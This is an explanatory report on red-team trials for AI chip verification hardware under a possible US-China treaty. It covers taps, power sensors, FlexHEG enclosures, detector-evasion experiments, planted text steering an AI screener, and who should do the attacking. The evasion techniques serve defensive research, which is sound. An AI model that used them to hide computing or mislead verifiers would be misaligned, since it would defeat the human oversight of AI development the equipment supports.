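# Red-team trials as a condition for relying on AI chip verification hardware

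## What AI verification hardware does and what a red-team trial tests

AI verification hardware is equipment for checking how a data centre uses its AI chips. Most of it exists only as designs and early prototypes. Researchers propose it for a future treaty in which rival governments, usually the United States and China in their examples, agree to limit the AI systems they develop or deploy. Some of these researchers add the condition that capable, well-funded attackers should try to defeat the equipment before any government relies on it. A red team is a group that attacks a system as a real adversary would, to find its weaknesses early. In a red-team trial, the group attacks a prototype for a planned period, with stated goals, access, budget and rules for reporting.

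Verification addresses a familiar problem in arms control. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) argues that a state may refuse to limit its own AI development if it cannot trust others to do the same, because one-sided restraint could leave it at a strategic disadvantage. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how mere suspicion that rivals are breaking the rules can lead a party to speed up too, for fear of falling behind. An inspector whom everyone trusted would solve this. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) think such a body would be extremely hard to find or create among today's major powers, so in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* they look to equipment instead.

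The literature borrows the terms "prover" and "verifier" from computer security. The prover is the party whose AI hardware is being inspected. It wants to show that it has kept the rules, but it may be lying. The verifier checks the prover's claims, and may use the inspection to steal secrets. Either can be a government. The prover declares what its large clusters did, and the verifier has to establish that the declaration is accurate, that the declared work is allowed, that the known clusters did nothing else, and that there are no hidden clusters. Most of the hardware described below deals with known clusters. Finding secret data centres depends largely on other methods, such as tracking chips from the factory onwards.

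### The kinds of prototype

Some checks could run inside the AI chip. Secure boot lets a chip start only with approved system software, and a private key stored in the chip lets that software sign statements, called attestations, about what it is running. Confidential computing adds a trusted execution environment, a protected area of the processor meant to keep code and data safe even from the machine's owner. Baker and colleagues sketch chips that would sign a certificate for each piece of work, recording the model, code and data used to produce each result. This approach gives the most direct view of what a chip did, but it also has the hardest security problem, because the same chip does the work and signs the record of it, and engineers usually cannot repair a flaw in finished silicon. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million Nvidia H100 chips would cost $120 billion.

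A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, moves the checking to a separate device. In the design of Petrie and colleagues, a guarantee processor sits between the AI chip and everything else, reads what goes in and out, and signs claims such as "this model took fewer than X operations to train" without giving the exact figure. A sealed enclosure surrounds both. If someone interferes with it, the enclosure wipes the secret keys and can blow microscopic fuses that permanently disable the AI chip. Petrie and Aarne (2025) write in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that an enclosure used only to check past behaviour can be merely tamper-evident, meaning that interference leaves a trace an inspector can find. Guaranteeing future behaviour requires a tamper-resistant enclosure that disables the chip before an attacker can bypass the rules. Engineers could add a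 FlexHEG to existing chips sooner than they could build one into new chips, but the added version might be easier for an attacker to detach.

Network taps copy or fingerprint the data passing over a cable without modifying the chips. The design in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) puts the tap on the link between the data centre and the outside world, where it hashes all the traffic. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any of the underlying data changes. The verifier later picks samples from this record, and the prover must show that declared work accounts for them. One way to show this is recomputation, in which trusted computers rerun the declared work and compare the outputs.

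Analog sensors measure power, heat or electromagnetic emissions from outside. During training of a large model, the chips switch about once a second between heavy computation and exchanging results, so their power draw rises and falls in a pattern that serving a model doesn't produce. A power reading reveals little about models or data, which helps when rivals fear for their trade secrets. However, *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) points out that a power meter cannot by itself confirm that the declared work ran, and that the prover controls the workload, clock speeds and idle states that affect the reading.

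None of these methods is close to being used in a treaty. In May 2026, over 100 researchers and engineers discussed them at a workshop hosted by the research organisations FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety. The workshop's report, *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), describes many of the approaches as not yet ready to deploy at scale.

### One claim, from the cable to the conclusion

Suppose a government declares that a cluster ran only inference, meaning it served finished models to users and trained no new ones. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft by Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, follows a single user request through a tap-based system. In his design, verifying the claim depends on seven steps, and a prover who defeats the right one can make the verifier believe something false.

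1. Inspectors draw a boundary around the cluster and tap every cable that crosses it. A prover could hide another cable, or send data out by radio, by sound or along the power lines. Cankaya does not expect to close these routes completely. He aims to hold them below kilobits per second, and leaves open how much hidden work a given trickle of data would allow.
2. The tap hashes the traffic and sends only the hashes to the verifier. Silencing the tap gains the prover nothing, because the verifier would notice the gap. The prover has to make it produce plausible false hashes.
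3. The prover stores the traffic itself and writes a manifest, a list of which hashes belong to which piece of work. It can mislabel a training job here. It cannot quietly lose the data, since a missing or mismatched record counts as a failed check.
4. The verifier challenges records at random. If a fraction *p* of the records is false and the verifier checks *n* of them, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With 300 checks that comes to 95% if one record in a hundred is false, but only 26% if one in a thousand is. It takes about 3,000 checks to get the rarer kind of cheating back up to 95%. The formula also assumes that checking a false record always exposes it, and an attacker will work on exactly that assumption.
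5. Computers in a sealed-off room rerun the sampled work. Each side supplies a machine that it trusts, and a third party supplies another. The rerun needs exact details of the original, such as the software versions and the number of requests processed together, and false details might yield a false match. A corrupted machine that held the claimed answer could simply return it, so Cankaya withholds the answer from the machine that does the heavy computing.
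6. Software then screens the reconstructed work. Was it inference, and did it use an approved model? If an AI system does the screening, text planted in the data might steer its verdict.
7. The machines compare verdicts, and a short result leaves the room only if they agree. A prover in trouble can blame a malfunction, since a failed match looks the same whether the cause was cheating, a software bug or a stray cosmic ray.

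Even if every step holds, the verifier has not shown that the chips did only the declared work. The sampled records could all be true while the chips used spare capacity for training whose results had not yet passed through the tap. The verifier therefore also needs the sensors to help account for everything the chips did. Baker and colleagues use recomputation to check that the declared work is real, and power measurements to check that it adds up to the expected total. An attacker would look for work small enough to fall within the margins of error of both checks.

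### Why a working demonstration is weak evidence

Engineers normally test equipment under the conditions they expect it to meet, while an adversary looks for a condition under which it fails. Recent experiments on power sensing show this difference clearly.

In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a current probe to the supply of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of activity. He fitted a detector only to the permitted work (generating text, reading prompts and sitting idle) and had it flag anything that looked different. It flagged at least 99.9% of five-second windows of forbidden training, including training disguised in five ways. Running continuously, it caught all 188 hidden episodes that he scored, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds and one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

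Kimpson then tampered with the recordings that set the alarm threshold. They capture permitted work on the prover's own chip, so a prover could run some training while the verifier is recording. Kimpson added 18 windows of training to the original 340, about 5% of the total. Detection fell to zero for a run in which training shared the chip with declared inference. Permitted work set off no extra alarms, and the monitor would still have flagged more than 99% of plain, undisguised training, so a verifier who tested it with such training would not have noticed the tampering. An innocent mistake can do similar damage. When idle time went into the threshold recordings but not into the data used to fit the detector, the monitor missed all 188 episodes and gave no sign of a fault. A hostile government would first adapt its disguise to the detector, and Kimpson did not test that.

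A companion study, *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026), used simulated power data to test a meter covering a whole facility. The meter detected at least 96% of training runs when the operator made no attempt to hide them. The study then tried eight ways of hiding training, and seven failed. The eighth, extreme variation in the amount of work per training step, concealed training in up to 73% of five-minute observations. If the study had tested only the other seven, the detector would have seemed unbeatable. Over a full day, the meter still caught at least 87% of runs that used the eighth strategy, and in small-scale tests the operator needed 93–267% more computing to reach the same result. For a treaty, the amount of extra computing needed may be more useful to know than the detection rate.

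Classifiers that learn from labelled examples of training show the same pattern. Kimpson reports that one by Gargiulo and Kulp reached 97% accuracy on unfamiliar models, but detection fell to between 48% and 88% against a diluted form of fine-tuning it had not seen. A second test of theirs raised detection to at least 98%, which is encouraging, but nobody would have known the fix was needed without the attack.

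In all of these studies, the researchers mostly attacked their own detectors with methods they had devised themselves. A state, as Cankaya notes, could build a replica of the monitoring system, rehearse attacks in secret, and use only the reliable ones in the field. It would also target whichever part of the system was least likely to catch it, so a high average detection rate gives little assurance. Cankaya replies that the attacker must get through every layer on every attempt and stay hidden throughout. That makes evasion harder, but how much harder depends on layers that no one has yet tested together.

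### Evasion, leaks and the problem of whom to trust

A trial has to look for two failures, evasion and leaks. Evasion means the prover does forbidden computing without being detected. A leak means the verifier or an outsider gets the equipment to reveal more than the parties agreed to. Equipment that leaks is no use to a treaty even if it detects every violation, because no government would allow it to be installed.

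A defence against one failure can make the other possible. In Cankaya's design, the verifier's tap might leak secrets by subtly altering the light it sends down the fibre. The prover therefore receives the signal and re-sends it through its own equipment, which removes any such alterations. But this puts the prover's equipment between the tap and the verifier, where it could change the hashes. Cankaya adds a fibre splitter that returns a copy of the re-sent signal to the verifier's device for comparison. A team that looked only for leaks might approve the prover's equipment without checking the splitter.

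A malicious machine can pass one bit of information to the verifier by deliberately returning a wrong answer, so the parties would have to agree on how many faults to tolerate. The reruns happen in a room where model weights and customer data are unencrypted, and Cankaya thinks even a few bits leaked from there could matter.

Commercial security seldom has to deal with this much distrust. A cloud customer who uses confidential computing may distrust the company that runs the machines, but still trusts the chip's designer and manufacturer and the way they manage the keys. *AViD Workshop 2026* says that this trust is required and that current versions of confidential computing offer limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks. Under a treaty, the prover has the chips in its own building for years and may also have the chip maker's cooperation. Cankaya assumes that the prover and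 the verifier are each a government acting together with all its domestic companies.

In a Chinese data centre under American inspection, a Chinese chip manufacturer could help evade the checks by signing false attestations with a genuine key, while an American one could have built in a way to extract secrets. Looking inside the chip may not show whether it can be trusted. Cankaya cites researchers who built a hidden flaw by changing only the dopants, the impurities that give silicon its electrical properties, without adding circuitry or altering the layout. Even an electron microscope would struggle to find the change. He concludes that no digital component should need the trust of both sides.

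One interviewee with manufacturing experience told Baker and colleagues that many people inside a chip company would normally know about a change to an existing design, and each of them could talk. This makes collusion between a state and a chip company riskier for the state, but the verifier still has reason to include the attack in a trial, because a determined government can choose and watch the few people it involves.

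### How a trial differs from other tests

Functional testing checks whether a device does its job in normal use. Petrie and Aarne list many such requirements for a FlexHEG, including that it fit standard racks, work with the cooling system, add little network delay and seldom raise false alarms. A device can meet all of these requirements and still be easy for a competent attacker to defeat.

In certification, an outside body checks a product against a written standard. This can include serious attempts to break the product, but the certificate covers only the standard and the product's stated purpose, which will rarely include protecting against its own manufacturer. Baker and colleagues mention a highly certified security chip that a graduate student later broke.

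Formal proof is stronger where it applies, because it can show that a small design meets its specification under every possible input. Cankaya wants the most sensitive parts of his system to be small enough for this. But the proof covers only the design, so it can't rule out an altered dopant in the manufactured chip or a cable that someone ran behind the rack.

The term "red-teaming" also covers paper exercises, in which experts look for holes in a written proposal. Baker and colleagues did this for the mechanisms in their report, drawing on published work and 18 interviews. Such exercises are inexpensive and catch bad ideas before anyone builds them. Cankaya invites the same scrutiny of his draft, and distinguishes red-teaming a design on paper from red-teaming in the lab. Only lab tests can show, for example, that a seal lifts cleanly with a heat gun or that installers habitually leave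 a port open.

For evasion, the question Cankaya poses is in effect whether a red team can run undeclared work on the monitored hardware at a significant scale and get the results out. Success would show that the prototype can be evaded, but failure would show only that this team, with its access, time and money, did not find a way. A readiness gate, the test a prototype must pass before a treaty may rely on it, would need a way to decide whether such a failure is enough to approve the prototype. No one appears to have published the result of a red-team trial on a complete AI verification system.

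## The proposals to require attack before reliance

Baker and colleagues are the most explicit about when an attack should come. They suggest developing the equipment and running pilot programmes first, then "world-class red teaming", and only then manufacturing and adopting the equipment. They say the attackers could be companies, intelligence agencies or entrants in an international competition under the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

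The proposal is a single sentence in their notes for funders and researchers. They propose this order because the organisations needed for the later steps have limited time to give. They don't elaborate, but the reasoning is easy to reconstruct. An intelligence agency might lend its hardware specialists for a few months. If the specialists get a rough prototype, they will spend much of that time on faults the designers already know about, and the designers will then change the prototype so much that the findings no longer apply. Chip companies are also hard to enlist. One hardware security expert told Baker and colleagues that it is "very difficult" to persuade these companies to give up performance for security, so it makes sense to approach them with a finished design.

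A pilot in the first step can succeed without showing much about security. The UK AI Security Institute has used confidential computing to run safety evaluations with the AI company Anthropic and the privacy-software non-profit OpenMined. This shows that the parties can run a test while keeping their data from each other, as long as nobody attacks the processor. Baker and colleagues see reasons to expect that attackers could hack current versions of confidential computing.

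The proposal is worded tentatively, though. It says the steps "could be done in that order", but not that a treaty must wait for the trial or that a prototype that fails must go back to its designers. It says more firmly elsewhere that states cannot be confident in the technical forms of verification until research makes progress, and that red-teaming is one way to make that progress. Red-teaming in this proposal is thus mainly a way to improve the equipment. Making it a condition for relying on the equipment would require a further rule about what happens after each result.

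Their analysis of how to secure the equipment sets out four steps for each part of the system, from the verifier's software down to the silicon. The designer discloses the design, inspectors confirm that the real product matches it, testers search it for vulnerabilities, and engineers address any that are found. Red-teaming is one way to search, alongside formal proof and ordinary test cases. The attackers would therefore start with access to the design, and their results would apply to the installed equipment only if someone had confirmed that it matched the design.

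### Attacks on paper and attacks on equipment

Others ask for an attack much earlier, before there is anything to build. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists ten ways to detect forbidden training or data centres, and recommends red-teaming exercises as future work. In these exercises, researchers would brainstorm ways a state might hide a training run, then ways the verification methods might detect it, and then ways to evade that detection.

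Two of the ten methods need special hardware. One tracks the location of AI chips, and the other has chips report when someone uses them for a forbidden purpose. Wasil and colleagues suggest that a cheating state could spoof a chip's location, modify its hardware, rewrite its drivers and firmware (the low-level software that runs a device), or spread training out in sophisticated ways. This list is a good starting point for a laboratory test, but it doesn't show how difficult each attack would be. Rewriting the firmware, for example, could take an afternoon with a published exploit, or it could take several years and fail.

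Cankaya wants attacks both on paper and in the laboratory, and a separate research note, *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, shows why some design mistakes will only show up in hardware. It calls for demonstrations and pilots, beginning with equipment added to a cluster that only runs inference. One open question is whether a splitter leaves enough light in the fibre or engineers must amplify the signal afterwards. An amplifier would be one more device on the cable for an attacker to tamper with, and a red team can't examine it until a pilot has shown whether the system needs one.

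The forum version of his draft, *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, comes close to setting a pass level, under which evasion should be either very likely to be caught or too small to matter, and the equipment should not make the monitored facility less secure. The draft assumes that both sides are states with the most advanced hacking capabilities in the world. It can still tolerate some successful cheating because it treats the prover as a covert adversary, which cheats only if it expects not to be caught and so might stay honest even if some of its attacks would work. A red team applying this standard would have to estimate how often the system catches an attack and how much computing the attacker gains, not just report that it once got through.

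*FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposes devices that would guarantee compliance automatically as well as verify it. Baker and colleagues warn that a mechanism able to stop chips from breaking the rules also invites hostile use, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement. For a red team, sabotage therefore becomes a goal in its own right. An attacker who gained control of the mechanism could shut down a rival's data centres without hiding any computing or stealing any data, so a trial that looked only for evasion and leaks would miss this kind of attack.

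Neither of the two broad surveys of verification methods specifies a trial in enough detail to run one:

| | Wasil and colleagues | Baker and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | The researchers themselves | Companies, intelligence agencies or a NIST competition |
| Access | No equipment; ideas on paper | Disclosed designs and a developed prototype |
| Budget | None given | None given for the sequence |
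| Pass level | None given | None given for the sequence |
| Decision that depends on the result | None; the findings help improve the methods | None stated, although manufacture and adoption come next |

The gaps in the last two rows matter most. A government that had already announced a treaty, or a company that had already booked factory space, could decide that almost any result was good enough.

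### How far the field has got

Amodo, a hardware engineering company, publishes a Verification SitRep (situation report) that grades progress on the parts of a recomputation system. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* summarizes the grades. Work on the algorithms has made significant progress, but four other areas are "not on track": the security of the recomputation servers, the reporting of results, assurance that network taps are properly installed, and physical security and audits. Red-teaming of recomputation has not started.

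These grades are second-hand, and Lucid Computing passes them on without the schedule or criteria behind them, so "not on track" could mean a delay of a few months or of several years. They also cover only recomputation, not power sensors or FlexHEGs. Both companies have a stake. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes its own pilot, which uses network taps on a rack of Nvidia H200s, and Lucid is promoting a project to fill the gap shown in the grades. The pattern is still plausible, because researchers can improve an algorithm at a desk, while testing a seal or an installation procedure requires equipment, a building and people willing to let outsiders damage their property.

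If the grades are roughly right, there is little that a world-class team could attack as a complete system. Lucid Computing aims to have a red team at a government-funded research institute attack a complete system within 18 months, and says the design will be ready to scale up if it survives. Amodo describes the testbed as already operating. Lucid says the result will not be good enough for a treaty.

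The grades also suggest changing the three-step sequence so that tests of the physical parts do not wait for a complete system. Otherwise, nobody attacks those parts until the slowest piece of software is ready, even though a prover with the equipment in its own building would probably attack them first. A university laboratory could test seals, enclosures and tap installations now. The scarcest teams could then concentrate on attacks that cross from one component to another, such as the prover's relay altering hashes on their way to the verifier. They would also receive a prototype without the obvious faults, which is the purpose of the sequence.

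### The cost of finding a flaw late

The possible cost of repairs is a stronger reason than scarce expertise to attack the hardware before mass manufacture. If a red team breaks a prototype, the engineers revise the design and build another. At the $30,000 per H100 that Baker and colleagues use, the AI chips in a sixteen-chip pilot cost $480,000, and an attack on a tap or a seal need not destroy any of them. Fixing a flaw in custom silicon would cost more, since the designers would have to order a new version, but they would do so before anyone had bought the old one in bulk.

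The sums are much larger once the chips are in data centres. Baker and colleagues give $120 billion as the cost of replacing flawed chips, but this is a rough illustration. It assumes four million chips, which is an estimate of all the data-centre GPUs that Nvidia shipped in 2023. According to other figures they cite, Nvidia shipped half a million H100s in 2023 and 1.5 to 2 million in 2024. Replacing only those H100s would cost $60–75 billion. Neither total includes the chips sold since or the work lost while data centres wait for new ones. Even at $60 billion, a trial with a one-in-a-hundred chance of preventing the replacement would be worth $600 million.

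Governments might not replace flawed hardware. Baker and colleagues list cheaper responses: use other verification methods, stop relying on the vulnerable chips, or revoke the chips' cryptographic keys so that nobody accepts their signatures. Governments would then lose one form of verification, possibly in the middle of a dispute about whether someone had used the flaw to cheat. That loss is hard to value in money. A government that couldn't rule out months of hidden training might abandon the treaty.

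Flaws in firmware lie between these cases. A vendor can normally fix one by signing and distributing an update, at little cost per chip. But under a treaty, the vendor may be on the prover's side, and whoever can sign a repair can also sign a version with a back door. Baker and colleagues suggest that it may be possible to transfer authority to approve system software from the vendor to the verifier, but the prover would then have to let its rival decide what runs on its chips. Every update also introduces code that the red team never attacked. So a repair that takes engineers a week might take the two governments months to agree on, and until then the verifier would have to treat the chips as suspect.

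Manufacturers often store a chip's startup firmware in read-only memory, where it can't be updated. Researchers have found flaws in Apple's startup firmware that no software update could repair. Such flaws are effectively flaws in the silicon, so a trial before manufacture should spend more effort on the startup firmware than its small size would suggest.

Commercial products can become more secure through attacks after release. Baker and colleagues quote a 2024 report from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, on the iPhone's secure boot. Methods for bypassing it were common in the early to mid-2010s, but the publicly known ones now work only on phones whose software is several years out of date. This precedent is encouraging for the technology but a poor model for a treaty. Apple could keep selling phones while people were breaking their security. Rival governments would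 be relying on the equipment when it was least secure, and a state attacker would have good reason to keep its methods secret.

The case for attacking first also depends on the equipment. Trusted clusters, the sealed-off computers that rerun declared work, could be few, and Baker and colleagues point out that a verifier could make a small batch of corrected hardware for them. Power sensors and network taps are separate from the AI chips, so a fault in one would not require replacing the chip next to it. But keeping the margins of error small might take a sensor or tap for every chip, or millions of devices. One sensor per server rack would be cheaper to replace but would make it easier to hide computing. The strongest taps would require new versions of the networking hardware beside the chips, and a flaw found late in that hardware could be nearly as expensive as one in the chips themselves.

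### Before manufacture or before reliance

For some of the hardware, it is too late to hold a trial before manufacture. Nvidia, Huawei, Google and Graphcore have all built confidential computing into AI chips or announced plans to do so. Baker and colleagues think existing chips might be secure enough, although they doubt it. A trial can't recover the cost of making these chips, but governments can use it to decide whether to trust what the chips sign. A treaty would therefore need to make the trial a condition for relying on hardware, since that condition can apply to hardware of any age. For new hardware, it also makes sense to hold the main trial before mass manufacture.

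Chip companies seem unlikely to arrange such trials themselves. Academics in hardware security told Baker and colleagues that these companies rarely engage leading research laboratories to attack their products, and Intel reported that its own staff had found all 21 hardware vulnerabilities it discovered in 2024, though it has had partnerships for outside security reviews. A company that finds a serious flaw late in development may have to delay the product, which gives it a commercial reason not to look too hard. A government would change that incentive if it made a successful trial a condition of buying the equipment.

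Even after a prototype passes its trial, a state might slip an altered design into production. To check for this, Baker and colleagues propose choosing finished chips at random, removing their layers one at a time and scanning each layer with an electron microscope. Because modern chips can have up to 100 layers, they suggest working on several copies at once, taking each down to a different layer. They cite research indicating that this could reveal even some malicious analog circuits. The dopant change that Cankaya describes adds no circuit and would be harder to see. Overseeing the factory would help, as would giving the red team some units from the production line to attack alongside the prototypes.

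All this takes time, and governments may want the equipment before it is ready. According to Amodo, leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government on 28 July 2026 to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Baker and colleagues offer a partial solution. Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews need relatively little preparation, so an agreement could begin with those and add the technical checks later. It is unclear how well the programmes and interviews would work against a state that involves only a few closely watched people, but nobody would have to treat an untested device as reliable.

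Some preparation for manufacture can also happen during the trial. Cankaya says researchers need to compare how quickly factories could produce secure taps with realistic dates for deploying them. Leaving this comparison until after the trial would be wasteful, because a tap that survives attack as a handmade prototype may be too slow or expensive to produce in the thousands. The engineers would then have to change the design, and the red team would have to attack it again.

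## Who should do the attacking

A treaty that requires a red-team trial before parties rely on verification equipment must also settle who does the attacking. The people best able to break the equipment may have the least reason to admit that they did. Others can check a reported attack by repeating it, so the choice of team matters most when the team reports no attack, because it may have found one and kept it secret.

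When a red team reports no flaw, the strength of that evidence depends on the chance that the team would find a flaw if there were one, multiplied by the chance that it would report it. Suppose that half of all prototypes at this stage have a serious flaw. If an agency would find the flaw 80% of the time and always report it, its silence lowers the chance of a flaw from 50% to 17%. If the same agency reports only a quarter of what it finds, its silence lowers the chance only to 44%. A university group that is half as likely to find the flaw but reports everything lowers it to 38%. These numbers are made up, and nobody has measured the real ones, but they show that a moderately skilled team that reports everything can be more useful than a highly skilled team that withholds most of its findings.

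### The candidates

| Attacker | Skills and equipment | Independence | Reason to report or hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builder's own team | Knows the design best | None | A late flaw delays the product |
| Commercial security laboratory | Tools and staff for attacking chips | Depends on who hires it | Earns its fee by reporting, but wants the next contract |
| University group | Good at new kinds of attack; less money and secure space | High, apart from grants | Wants to publish |
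| Open contest | Many approaches; little time per entrant | High | Wants the prize, unless the flaw is worth more elsewhere |
| National laboratory | Large facilities and cleared staff | Answers to its government | The government decides |
| Intelligence agency | Experience of real, secret attacks | Answers to its government | Can use a secret flaw itself |
| Team from a treaty party | Can draw on all of the above | Answers to that party | Depends on which side the flaw would hurt |
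| Team from a third country | Seldom equal to a major state | Higher, unless the country is an ally | Gains little from evasion, but might want a leak |

The builder's engineers should attack first, since they know where the design is weakest and can start repairs at once. Their results should probably not count toward the readiness gate, because engineers will report fewer bugs if every report counts against the prototype. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) cites a warning by Wood and Duggan that red-teaming "is not an audit", and that treating it as one may lead people to share less about possible vulnerabilities.

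University groups have a reason to report the flaws they find, because academics normally want to publish. However, the parties to a treaty might have to keep an unrepaired flaw secret, which would remove that incentive. Journal editors also have little interest in a port that an installer left open, so a group that works for publication may neglect dull attacks that a state would use. Organisers could pay for dull findings and promise a date after which the group may publish.

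An open contest brings in more people, but their findings depend heavily on how much time they have. Feffer and colleagues reviewed six red-teaming exercises on generative AI systems, mostly run by companies. Crowdsourced teams with limited time concentrated on areas that were easy to attack and may have left harder ones untested. Contestants given a verification device would probably do the same and attack the software, which the organisers can copy for everyone. Few of them would get a rack of working AI chips on which to try hiding a training run.

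Teams from third countries would be more independent but less skilled. Baker and colleagues describe this trade-off in choosing a verifier. A prover may find it easier to trust a third party not to steal information or tamper with equipment, but third parties take longer to set up and lack the intelligence capabilities of major states. A Swiss team, for example, would gain little by helping the United States or China cheat, so a report that it had found no flaws would be more believable, but it might miss a flaw that the US National Security Agency would find. A third country might also want to exploit a leak itself, since the equipment would sit beside the most valuable AI models in the world. One compromise would be to put a third-country team in charge and have both parties lend it specialists.

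Few people in any of these groups have practised this kind of attack. Many of the computer security experts Baker and colleagues interviewed pointed out that it differs from the threats they usually consider.

The necessary skills are also spread across different professions. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) addresses a similar problem in its proposal to attack AI companies, with their consent, to test whether someone could secretly corrupt a model. Teams that are good at breaking into networks typically know little about machine learning, and machine-learning specialists may lack the methods of a state's hackers. The paper therefore proposes two sets of exercises, in which intelligence teams attack the infrastructure and private security firms try to corrupt the models.

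Dividing the attackers by specialty would miss some of the best attacks on verification hardware. Disguising a training run as ordinary inference is a machine-learning problem, and getting the results past a network tap is a networking problem. A team must solve both to evade verification. Specialists could work separately at first, but the trial would need a later round in which they work together.

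### When builders choose or pay their attackers

A builder that hires a security laboratory can choose one known to be gentle, leave the weakest component out of the test, stop the work early or keep the report to itself. Any of these can make the result misleading without anyone lying. The laboratory also has a reason to go easy, because it will be hoping for another contract, and a client that has just had to delay a product because of its findings may not offer one.

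Lucid Computing plans to give up several of these powers in its European testbed. The government-funded institute that hosts the cluster will set the test plan, and Lucid won't review it in advance. Lucid and the institute will agree on the publication terms before testing begins, and the results will be published whether or not the system withstands the attacks. Lucid will build the system and repair what the attackers break.

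Some conflicts of interest would remain. Lucid has chosen the first claims to test and announced targets for acceptance, including that every flaw rated high or critical be repaired. Whoever rates the flaws therefore helps decide whether the system passes, and Lucid doesn't say who will rate them or who will pay the attackers. The institute also uses the cluster for its own work, so it may be reluctant to approve attacks that could damage the machines. Even so, the plan is much better than letting the builder write the test, and it would be easy to copy.

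A treaty could go further by paying attackers from a common fund and having someone other than the builder choose them. Whether they should all receive the same fee regardless of what they find is less clear. A flat fee gives them no reason to hide a flaw, but little reason to keep looking if they find nothing in the first month. A bonus for each confirmed flaw would help, provided that the builder doesn't decide which flaws count.

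The publication rule matters because organisers otherwise choose what to reveal. Organisers published examples of harmful behaviour in only half the exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed, and they had no common standard for disclosure. Some had a good reason for secrecy, such as findings that touched on national security. But an outsider can't easily tell whether a report is short because the findings were dangerous or because they were embarrassing.

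### Why an agency's silence proves little

Under a treaty between the United States and China, each government would be a prover at home and a verifier abroad. If the NSA found a way to hide training from equipment that both countries used, it could report the flaw so that it was fixed for both, or keep it secret so that the United States had the option of cheating. Keeping it secret would risk China finding the same flaw and using it first. The NSA would face the same choice if it found a way to steal Chinese models through the equipment, because the method would also work against American models.

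If the agency reports nothing, it may have found nothing, or it may have found a flaw and kept it secret. It may also have held back its best methods, since using them in front of a rival would reveal them. The other government can't tell which of these happened. The agency could even report several minor flaws to build trust while keeping the most useful one secret.

The US government has faced this choice for years with ordinary software, and part of its policy is public. Under the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP), it decides whether to disclose a newly discovered flaw so that the product's maker can fix it, or to keep it secret for its own operations. The charter, *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017), favours disclosure unless there is a "demonstrable overriding interest" in using the flaw.

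The US government keeps secret how often it withholds vulnerabilities. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* states that the government disclosed 39 vulnerabilities in the 2023 fiscal year. Of these, 29 were first submissions and 10 were reconsidered cases from earlier years, which suggests that the government had initially withheld some of them. Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* explains that Congress receives a classified report with the number submitted for review and the number excluded from it through loopholes. The 39 could therefore be nearly all the vulnerabilities the agencies knew about or a small part of them. The intelligence agencies also do not collect figures on how many of the disclosed flaws were fixed.

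A rival government could learn from these figures that American agencies sometimes disclose flaws, but not how often they withhold them. Even a sincere American promise to report everything found in a treaty trial would be hard to believe, because the rival couldn't inspect how the agencies decide what to disclose.

Agencies sometimes want to disclose the flaws they find, though. *After the Flood* (Healey and Daniel, 2026) reports that some flaws were so dangerous that the NSA's hackers wanted to tell the software vendor. An agency has more reason to disclose a flaw when its own country relies on the product, and under a treaty both countries would rely on the verification equipment. But it has less reason when the repair would also help a rival.

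A secret flaw also loses much of its value once someone else finds it, so an agency gains less from secrecy when others are more likely to find it. Public disclosures of vulnerabilities rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026), and AI systems found some of the more serious ones. Healey and Daniel think the US process must change because AI will find many more flaws. Rediscovery may not add much pressure to disclose flaws in verification hardware, because few people outside the trial would have a sealed enclosure or a treaty network tap to examine.

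An agency that finds a flaw in verification equipment and doesn't disclose it may also fail to keep it secret. A group called the Shadow Brokers leaked top-secret NSA attack tools in 2016, according to Dark Reading's *White House Releases New Charter for Using, Disclosing Security Vulnerabilities* (2017). The Washington Times (2017) reported that attackers had used lost classified tools against victims in the United States and abroad. Knowledge of the flaw could leak in the same way, perhaps to the government the agency was supposed to be monitoring.

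### What government attack teams have done

Government teams can be very effective, and candid with their superiors, when they attack their own side. Banerjee and Aarne base their proposal on Eligible Receiver 97, a classified exercise that the US Defense Department ran in June 1997. Martelle's *Eligible Receiver 97* (2018) describes the exercise's design from declassified documents. An NSA red team played North Korean, Iranian and Cuban forces trying to make the United States change its policies, and a "blue team" from several agencies had to recommend responses. A Joint Chiefs of Staff memorandum of 9 June 1997, *Joint Staff Crisis Action Team Activation for ELIGIBLE RECEIVER 97-1*, set up a crisis team to coordinate the military staff's part.

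The scenario had three phases. In the first, the attackers targeted power grids and emergency telephone lines in eight American cities. In the second, they targeted military telephone and computer networks. The third, which the public didn't know about until the documents came out, added mock physical attacks, including a ship hijacking and hostage-taking.

The NSA team showed that it could compromise civilian infrastructure networks using ordinary equipment and tools commonly available on the internet. It also got into Defense Department networks and seriously disrupted military command. Keith Abernethy, the team's chief targeting officer, said that the defenders were on the run by the third day, although his team had used only about 30% of what it could have. The exercise also showed that officials had difficulty telling a crime from a foreign attack, and so didn't know whether the military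 or the police should be in charge of the response.

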